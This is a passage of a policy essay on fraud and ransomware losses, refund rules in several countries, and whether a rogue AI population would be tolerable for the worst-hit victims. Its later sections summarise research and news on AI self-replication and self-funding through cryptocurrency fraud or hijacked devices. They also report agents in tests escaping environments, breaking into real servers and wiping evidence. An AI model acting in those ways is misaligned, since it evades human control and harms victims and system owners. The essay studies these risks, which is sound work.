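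The government refused to pay, and Conti attacked other public bodies. On 8 May, his first day in office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. Importers and exporters had to use paper forms while goods waited at the ports, and some teachers received the wrong pay or none. The main tax and customs systems were down for about two months.

On 31 May, before the government had recovered, another criminal group, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the country's public hospitals and clinics. Staff shut down the agency's digital medical records to contain the damage, and patients missed tens of thousands of appointments.

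In Costa Rica, a single agency provides most hospital care and a single ministry collects most taxes, so each attack affected almost everyone who needed the service. Patients and importers in a larger or richer country might have had alternatives. When ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego, for example, nearby hospitals on separate systems took in the patients. A small country also has few specialists, and many of Costa Rica's were already busy with the first attack when the second began.

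Costa Rica relied heavily on outside help, including from the United States, Spain and Microsoft. The United States later pledged $25 million to strengthen the country's defences, more than Conti's highest demand. A poorer country with fewer allies might not receive as much. But Costa Rica was unusually exposed because so many of its public services had gone digital. A government that still keeps medical records on paper would lose less in a similar attack, although it provides a worse service the rest of the time.

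### People forced to commit fraud

Some of the people harmed most by online fraud are forced to commit it. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia advertise well-paid jobs, often on social media, then hold applicants in guarded compounds and make them run investment and romance scams on people in other countries. Workers who refuse or miss their targets may be beaten, and some groups demand a ransom from their families.

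Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals have trafficked more than 220,000 people into these compounds. The UN human rights office's 2023 estimates of at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia add up to the same number. More recently, CGAP cited a UN figure of several hundred thousand people from 66 countries.

These figures are all estimates. The UN based its 2023 figures on what it called credible sources, and researchers cannot interview a random sample of people inside guarded compounds. Some workers arrive willingly but then cannot leave, while others stay for the pay, so the number held by force depends on how an investigator defines force. The compounds also move when police raid them. The later UN figure is higher, which may reflect better information, wider coverage or real growth.

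Even if far fewer than 220,000 people were held captive, the harm to them would be large, and fraud statistics leave it out. The British Home Office values a year in full health at £70,000. At that value, captivity that halved a person's quality of life for one year would be a harm of £35,000, or £7.7 billion for 220,000 people. That is more than twice what fraudsters took from individuals in England and Wales in the year to March 2024.

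## After a theft, who ends up paying?

Someone who loses $50,000 to a criminal may get back all of it or nothing, depending on how the money left the account and which country's rules apply. In most rich countries, banks must usually refund consumers for unauthorised payments. If a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, many countries let the bank refuse a refund. Two equally careful people can end up with very different losses because of choices legislators and regulators have made.

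### The American rules

The federal rule Regulation E protects American consumers against unauthorised use of debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. It limits a customer's loss according to how quickly they report the theft, and carelessness does not raise the limits. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing bears at most $50 of the loss. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who does not report a theft within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

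A small difference in how a fraud is carried out can determine whether a payment counts as authorised. Suppose a caller poses as the bank's fraud department. If the customer reads out a security code and the caller uses it to move the money, the bank must normally refund the customer, but if the customer makes the same transfer on the caller's instructions, the bank generally owes nothing.

Businesses have weaker protection because Regulation E covers only personal and household accounts. Their electronic transfers generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If the bank and the firm agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss even if it never authorised the payment. The firm can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the criminal did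 not get in through the firm's staff or systems, which is hard to do after a break-in. A shop owner whose laptop is infected could lose $50 from a personal account and $50,000 from the shop's account at the same bank.

Article 4A gives even less protection to a firm whose bookkeeper pays a false invoice, because the firm authorised the payment. The receiving bank can generally rely on the account number alone, even if the payment names someone other than the account holder, unless it knows that the name and number do not match.

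Congress has shown little sign of changing this. In July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee supported giving banks more time before they release deposited funds, but declined to make them bear losses from scam payments that customers authorised (Pape 2026, *GOP fraud plan*). Other companies that handle stolen money sometimes pay after a lawsuit. Walmart paid $10 million in 2025 to settle FTC charges that it had let scammers use its money transfer service. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers in the 2025 financial year, about 2% of what they reported losing to fraud in 2025.

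### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank normally has five business days to pay the refund and can then reclaim half from the bank that received the stolen money. Receiving banks had rarely paid anything before, although they provide the accounts that criminals use.

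The rule covers individuals, charities and microenterprises. It would not cover the ten-person shop-fitting firm that lost £83,000 in the earlier example, because the firm has one employee too many to be a microenterprise.

A bank can deduct up to £100 from each refund and need not pay more than £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) originally set the cap at £415,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) lowered it, partly to protect payment firms' finances, and expected the new cap to cover 99.8% of scams in full but only 90% of the money lost, because the largest losses exceed it. Someone who lost $310,000, the average six-figure loss among older Americans in the FTC's data, would get back about $114,000 under the new cap, whereas the original cap would have covered the whole loss.

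Banks can refuse a refund if the customer lied about the fraud or was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning that a payment was probably a scam. The bank has to prove negligence. It cannot use the negligence exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer's personal circumstances made it harder to resist the scam. The £85,000 cap still applies to these vulnerable customers.

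The rule also excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within the same bank, and claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. The time limit could exclude many investment scams, which victims take up to 18 months on average to report, according to data from a claims company cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) is reconsidering the limit and expects to announce its decision on changes to the rule in May 2027.

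### Results so far

Victims now get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months of the refund rule, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in eligible claims, but about three in ten claims were ineligible. Frontier evaluated the rule for the regulator and found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses, including those that firms did not have to refund.

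Refunds still depend heavily on the bank. Frontier found that firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of this range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason. Firms classified customers as vulnerable in 2% to 38% of claims. Their customers probably differ, but one bank could easily refund someone with early dementia when another would refuse.

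The evidence that the rule reduced fraud is weaker. Frontier estimates that the value of scams in the main domestic payment system fell by 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits the theory that making receiving banks pay gave them a reason to act, but firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next anyway.

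Other figures, from the trade association UK Finance, show that losses from authorised payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, Reuters). Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment and included only those reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) counts them when banks close the claim, so its 2025 total includes older scams. However, it argues that Frontier's method misses frauds that victims discover late.

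In the first half of 2026, cases rose 25% from a year earlier and losses rose 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Late discovery is a less convincing explanation for this rise, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly when the goods do not arrive. The early reduction in fraud may therefore not have lasted.

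Some criminals probably also moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Frontier estimates that individuals' losses from international scam payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, while scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. However, cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule took effect. Which? also points to a sharp increase in scam transfers within the same bank.

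### The European Union, Australia and Singapore

European Union law already makes banks refund most unauthorised payments, but victims of authorised fraud, who are tricked into making the payment themselves, have had much weaker rights. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. Victims of fake investment platforms would have no equivalent automatic right. In Ireland, authorised fraud took €74.8 million and made up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. Ireland's central bank told lenders in December 2026 to do more to protect customers, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

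Australia passed a law in 2025 that lets the government impose anti-scam duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a company that fails in these duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, argues that many victims still bear the cost.

Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, covers certain phishing scams in which a criminal uses a fake website to steal a customer's login details. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that customers authorise themselves, so it does not help victims of most investment and romance scams.

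### One $50,000 loss, four outcomes

At the mid-2026 exchange rate, $50,000 is about £37,300, well below Britain's cap. The table assumes that the victim is an individual who reports promptly and qualifies for any available refund.

| How the money left | Victim's loss | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen debit card, United States | $50 at most | The bank or the shop that accepted the card |
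| Tricked bank transfer, Britain | About $134 at most | The two banks, about $24,900 each |
| Tricked bank transfer, United States | $50,000, less any money recovered | Nobody |
| Cryptocurrency sent to a criminal | $50,000, less any money recovered | Nobody |

In Britain, victims of unauthorised fraud such as card theft get a full refund in more than 98% of cases, according to Take Five, a fraud awareness campaign. Card networks often pass the cost of a fraudulent online purchase from the bank to the seller, which may be a small shop.

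### Getting the money back

Victims with no right to a refund depend on someone freezing the money before the criminal moves it. The FBI asks banks to do this through a process it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 it made 3,900 such attempts, involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. At that rate, the American victim in the table would lose about $21,000 instead of $50,000.

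Very few victims benefit from this process. The 3,900 attempts equal about 0.4% of complaints, and the frozen money is about 3% of reported losses. The average attempt involved almost $300,000. The FBI probably also acts mainly when it has a realistic chance of success, so its 58% success rate would not apply to a typical theft.

The FBI does not give success rates by how quickly victims reported, but individual cases show why speed matters. In August 2025, home buyers sent $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. When the FBI contacted the receiving bank, the full amount was still in the account. In another case, a Missouri buyer lost $1.3 million, and the FBI had the account frozen. A month later, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall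 it.

Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to recover because no bank can recall a completed payment. An exchange can sometimes freeze the money, but a criminal can move it through several accounts within minutes, and many investment scam victims discover the fraud too late for a freeze to help. Complaints to the FBI that involved cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in reported losses in 2025, more than half the total.

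The process recovers little of what older adults lose, probably because of delay and payment method. In 642 attempts to freeze their money, banks froze $32.9 million, about half of the amount involved but only 0.4% of older adults' reported losses. Only 64 of the attempts concerned investment or cryptocurrency fraud.

In PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), victims who reported to their bank had a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher than those who reported elsewhere. Reporting to a bank may help, but people who lost money through a bank or card are also more likely to contact a bank than people who paid in cryptocurrency, and they are easier to refund.

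### Do other customers pay for refunds?

A bank can recover the cost of refunds through higher fees or lower interest on savings, or its shareholders can bear the cost. The bank can also reduce its risk by delaying payments or closing accounts, which affects customers who have never been defrauded.

The cost per person is small in Britain. Firms refunded £249.6 million under the rule in the year to March 2026, or about £4.50 for each of roughly 55 million adults. Frontier found that total refund costs had not risen, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. But firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, or about £1 per adult. The share of this that customers pay through fees is unknown. Most firms could absorb the cost, but one firm's refund costs rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue.

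There is less evidence on delays and closed accounts. Frontier found that checks had increased on cryptocurrency and international payments, and on customers who seemed vulnerable, but use of the main payment system kept growing. Some firms and other organisations worried that banks might drop riskier customers, but Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year.

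The costs and benefits are close. Subtracting firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier then added £18 million for a possible fall in scams not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million in case the rule caused the whole increase in international scams. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Including the regulator's earlier estimate of £6 million to £25 million for the cost of delayed payments would make that range mostly negative.

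These sums leave out the distress that prevented scams would have caused. Frontier thinks 34,800 fewer scams now happen each year. If each would have caused a tenth of the £2,509 in distress that Which? estimated for the average victim, including that distress would add almost £9 million a year to the benefits. The sums also count a pound lost by a bank the same as a pound lost by a retired person, so they exclude the value of protecting people from ruin, which is the main argument for refunds.

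### Do refunds make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will cover the loss. It is most plausible in purchase scams, where a buyer may knowingly take a chance on an unfamiliar seller. It is less plausible when victims believe they are moving their savings to safety, because they do not expect to need a refund.

British data show little sign of moral hazard so far. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. Frontier found that they rejected only 0.2% of claims because the customer had invented the fraud. But these figures count only the cases banks could prove, and some banks told Frontier that gross negligence was hard to establish. Moral hazard could also grow as more people learn that they can get refunds, since only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025.

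Refund rules also affect how much care companies take. Without them, a bank loses little when a customer sends money to a criminal, and the bank that holds the criminal's account loses even less. Firms told Frontier that the British rule had led them to strengthen or speed up their fraud controls. The rule gives online platforms no such incentive, although 58% of British cases in the first half of 2026 began on them. UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to take more responsibility, which would also reduce its members' costs.

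## Would a nuisance-level rogue AI population be tolerable for those hit hardest?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a self-sustaining population of rogue AI systems. If one appeared and raised the losses reported to the FBI by 10%, it would cost about $2.1 billion a year, less than 0.01% of US economic output. If the added losses fell on the same kinds of people as current losses do, each year about 1,200 more older Americans would lose over $100,000 each.

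### How rogue AI systems could support themselves

The non-profit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the basic idea in 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI system making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to buy more computing power. METR's 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* then treated AI agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat.

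A copy that rents its computing power has to earn at least the rent. The essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* assumes a price of $1 an hour. That is still realistic, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used capable models that run on a single processor costing $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The average loss per investment fraud complaint to the FBI in 2025 was $118,500, enough to run one copy for 7 to 13 years. If a population spent $2.1 billion a year entirely on computing power, it could run between 120,000 and 240,000 copies.

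Such a system could avoid banks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that keep their earnings in cryptocurrency wallets, which belong to whoever holds the keys and require no proof of identity. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, suggests that an AI system on outside computers might pay its own bills or run at the expense of people unaware of it.

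A rogue AI population could also steal its computing power. In a study for the AI company Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. They expect the number of infected devices to take days to double, which is slow for malicious software. At one doubling every five days, 100 devices would become 6,400 in a month if nobody removed any. A population like this would need little money and might commit less fraud, but it would have to break into every device it used.

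### Why some expect it to stay small

Sceptics argue that rogue systems would have to hide constantly while using far less computing power than the leading AI companies, whose newer models could help defenders. A population that rented thousands of processors would also have to move large sums, which could attract police attention. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for now is finding computers that are easy to break into and powerful enough to run a capable model.

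*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* also expects the number of copies to level off, but it compares the result to an endemic virus because one surviving copy could restart the spread. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects them. An organisation that deploys agents can cap their spending and numbers, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that no single party could shut down a population that had already escaped.

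The essay also argues that if defenders remove the copies that are easiest to find, the survivors will be the ones best at hiding, and their descendants may be harder to control. The assumption that the population would remain only a nuisance for decades may therefore be optimistic.

### How close AI systems have come

Models can already copy themselves in tests. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the best model that ran from its own files broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy there in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate test, it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents after a single instruction. The researchers had prepared the targets, which lacked the defences a well-run company would have.

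Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, small by current standards, could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They project that by the end of 2026 such models could match the larger ones that already succeed in simplified tests. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), these tests left out some security measures and did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

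AI agents have also attacked real organisations during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models compromised real systems because a misunderstanding with a partner had left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

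None of these agents became an independent population. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies break-ins and break-outs as having happened and full escape as still hypothetical. Some experts told ABC News that the agents were only pursuing goals that people had set, and one called the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. That distinction matters for predicting whether AI systems will start to replicate on their own initiative, but someone who loses their savings is no better off if the cause was negligence.

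### Crime that already uses AI

The nearest evidence on who would suffer comes from crimes that people commit using AI. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Older adults filed 14% of these complaints but bore 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Their share of all reported losses was similar, at 37%, so AI has not obviously changed how losses are divided between age groups.

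The figures are a poor measure of how much crime involves AI. The FBI points out that many victims don't realise when a criminal has used it, but the category could also include a fake trading platform that merely advertised AI. The FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so the data can't show a trend.

Criminals have also used AI against institutions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. A person directed the attacks, but the agent did much of the work that would once have needed a skilled team. Such a case would barely show up in the FBI's AI category, which contains only 16 ransomware complaints and no ransomware losses.

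AI is also making it harder to keep software secure. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but with twice as many flaws, they have twice as many ways to break in. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the weakness. An organisation that updates automatically may be safer than before, while a school with old machines, or a town whose only IT worker is months behind on updates, is in more danger.

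### What a 10% rise would look like

A rogue AI population that added 10% to the $20.877 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would cause another $2.09 billion in losses, or about $6 per American. Reported losses grew by twice that total between 2024 and 2025, so such an increase could happen without an obvious jump in the figures.

In 2025, 12,444 older complainants lost more than $100,000 each. If losses per case stayed the same, a 10% rise in the number of cases would add about 1,244 such victims a year. The increase would be smaller if the rogue systems took 10% more from each existing victim, because only people who now lose between about $91,000 and $100,000 would cross the threshold. The increase would be larger if many victims never report their losses.

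Rogue AI systems might also target different victims than human criminals do. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, which could make small thefts more worthwhile. It might also search for institutions with weak security. The table compares three possibilities.

| Where the extra crime falls | Extra reported losses | Main effect in a year |
|---|---|---|
| On the same kinds of victims as now | $2.1 billion | About 1,200 more older people lose over $100,000 each |
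| On many small victims | $2.1 billion | About 21 million people lose $100 each |
| On hospitals and other institutions, through ten times as much ransomware | $0.3 billion | About 110 more Medicare patients die |

The third row assumes that hospital attacks, and the deaths that Neprash and colleagues attribute to them, rise in step with ransomware as a whole. Reported losses rise by only 1.4%, the smallest increase in the table, because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out most of the damage. A rogue AI population could therefore cause deaths even if its effect on annual reported losses looked small enough to count as a nuisance.

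### Counting every dollar equally

The simplest standard is to compare total losses with the cost of preventing them. By this standard, the first two rows of the table are equally bad. A government should spend up to $2.1 billion a year to prevent either, and tolerate the crime if prevention costs more.

A proper total would also include distress and deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which would add about $1.4 billion to the third row but still leave the total below 0.01% of economic output. Sourbut's description of today's cybercrime costs as "largely manageable" is reasonable in the sense that a rich country can afford them, but that doesn't mean each victim can.

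### Giving more weight to poorer victims

Economists often assume that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to evaluating public spending, turns this into a formula. In the 2022 edition, the weight w on a gain or loss is

w = (median income ÷ the person's income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. For someone on half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so a loss of $100,000 counts as about $246,000. If the whole $2.1 billion came from such people, it would count as $5.1 billion. That is still less than 0.02% of output.

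The formula can also give less weight to a ruined victim's loss. Someone with twice the median income has a weight of 0.41, so a $100,000 loss counts as only $41,000. This could apply to some of the older people who lose most, because a criminal can take $300,000 only from someone who has savings or can borrow.

The weights are meant for small changes, and they understate large losses because each dollar lost hurts more than the one before. The retired person in the earlier example loses $310,000 and must live on a $24,000 pension instead of about $50,000 a year. Under the Green Book's assumption about the value of money, this is about 1.6 times as bad as taking the same sum in tiny amounts from people who spend $50,000 a year. Income weighting therefore gives concentrated losses more weight, but enough small losses can still outweigh the ruin of any number of people.

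### Limiting the risk to each person

Safety regulators often limit the risk that any one person faces, whatever the total risk across the population. For members of the public, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, normally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

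The United States has roughly 80 million older adults, so 1,244 more six-figure losses a year would add a risk of about one in 64,000 a year for each of them, or about one in 2,600 over 25 years. The existing risk, based on reported cases, is about one in 6,400 a year.

The HSE's limits are for the risk of death, so they do not apply directly to losing $100,000. If we assume, for illustration, that such a loss is a tenth as bad as death, the added risk equals a one in 640,000 chance of death, which is slightly too high to ignore but far below the limit. However, the HSE considers people with high exposure as well as averages. If someone with early dementia is ten times as likely as the average older adult to suffer such a loss, their existing risk equals a one in 6,400 chance of death, which is over the limit even without rogue AI.

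At the rate Neprash and colleagues found, ransomware causes about 12 deaths a year among the roughly 36 million people in traditional Medicare, a yearly risk of about one in three million. Ten times as many deaths would raise the risk to about one in 300,000, which is well within the limit but too high to ignore. But for patients already in hospital when an attack begins, the risk of dying because of it is about one in 75. Ransomware can therefore meet a standard based on yearly risk even though the danger would shock anyone who knew which hospital would be attacked next.

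The HSE attaches two further conditions to the word "tolerable": people put up with the risk to secure some benefit, and they can be confident that somebody is controlling it properly. A rogue AI population meets neither, because its victims get nothing in return and, by definition, no responsible person controls it. The public does benefit from the freely available models that make such a population possible, but most of that benefit goes to people other than those who lose their savings.

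### Many small benefits against one grave harm

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to adding up small benefits when someone else faces a grave harm. In his example, equipment has fallen on a man, Jones, in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football, which is a much weaker objection than Jones's.

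Scanlon's view and a comparison of total costs give different answers in some realistic cases. Suppose stricter checks on payments and rented computers would stop all the extra crime but cost every American $10 a year in fees and delays. The checks would cost $3.4 billion to prevent $2.1 billion in losses, so they fail a comparison of totals. They look justified on Scanlon's view, because nobody who pays $10 has as serious a complaint as someone who loses their retirement savings.

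Critics reply that people often accept small risks of grave harm for small benefits. If only the complaint of whoever ended up worst off mattered, building a television network could be wrong because an electrician might die doing it. Some philosophers who share Scanlon's general approach therefore compare people's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be.

In that version, the average older American might sensibly refuse the checks. A one in 64,000 chance of losing $310,000 is an expected loss of about $5 a year, or $8 if the loss is 1.6 times as bad as its dollar value, and both are less than the $10 fee. For someone ten times as likely to be a victim, the expected loss is about $50, so the checks are well worth the fee.

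The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether society can tell in advance who is most at risk, and to some extent it can. Older people with low scam awareness are more likely to develop dementia, fraudsters keep lists of people who have paid before, and towns know whether they have working backups. If a policy tolerates the crime because the average risk is small, these people and towns must bear far more of that risk than everyone else.

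### Would it really make things worse?

Rogue AI systems might displace human criminals instead of adding to their thefts. If half of what the AI systems took would otherwise have gone to human criminals, the net rise in losses would be 5%, and about 620 more older people a year would lose over $100,000. Criminal groups that could not compete might also hold fewer people captive in scam compounds. But displacement requires some limit on how much there is to steal, and reported losses rose by 26% in 2025 with little sign of a limit. Human criminals can also use AI to compete. Displacement would also replace gangs that police can arrest with AI systems that have no owner to arrest.

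AI may also help the people who are least able to defend themselves. A phone could warn its owner during a suspicious call, and an agent could install updates for a town that cannot afford a second technician. This could outweigh the harm from a small rogue population, but only if the tools reach the people who need them. When the federal government stopped paying for MS-ISAC, its membership fell by 70%, even though many small governments had few alternatives. Protection built into phones and bank accounts and switched on by default is more likely to work than anything victims have to find and buy.

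Refunds address concentrated losses more directly. Spread across all American adults, $2.1 billion is about $8 each. A full refund would remove most of the financial complaint of someone who had lost their savings, and much of the reason to treat that loss differently from many small ones. But many victims have no right to a full refund, even in Britain. Refunds also don't reduce criminals' income unless they give companies a reason to block more payments, and they can't undo a hospital patient's death or the exposure of a journalist's source.

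The hardest objection to answer is that societies already accept similar harm. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly one in 8,700, which is above the HSE's limit for the public. The philosopher Alastair Norcross has used road travel to argue that people do trade lives for convenience and that doing so is not irrational. But driving meets conditions that a rogue AI population does not: most people who face its danger also benefit from it, and governments license drivers, require insurance and investigate crashes.

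Online crime by humans is a closer comparison. It offers its victims no benefit, and governments control it badly, yet nobody proposes closing the internet to stop it. A harm can therefore be unacceptable to its victims without justifying every means of preventing it. The same would be true of a rogue AI population. The losses of those hit hardest would justify spending more on prevention than the $2.1 billion it would save, and compensating people who were harmed anyway, but not every measure that might eradicate the rogue AIs.
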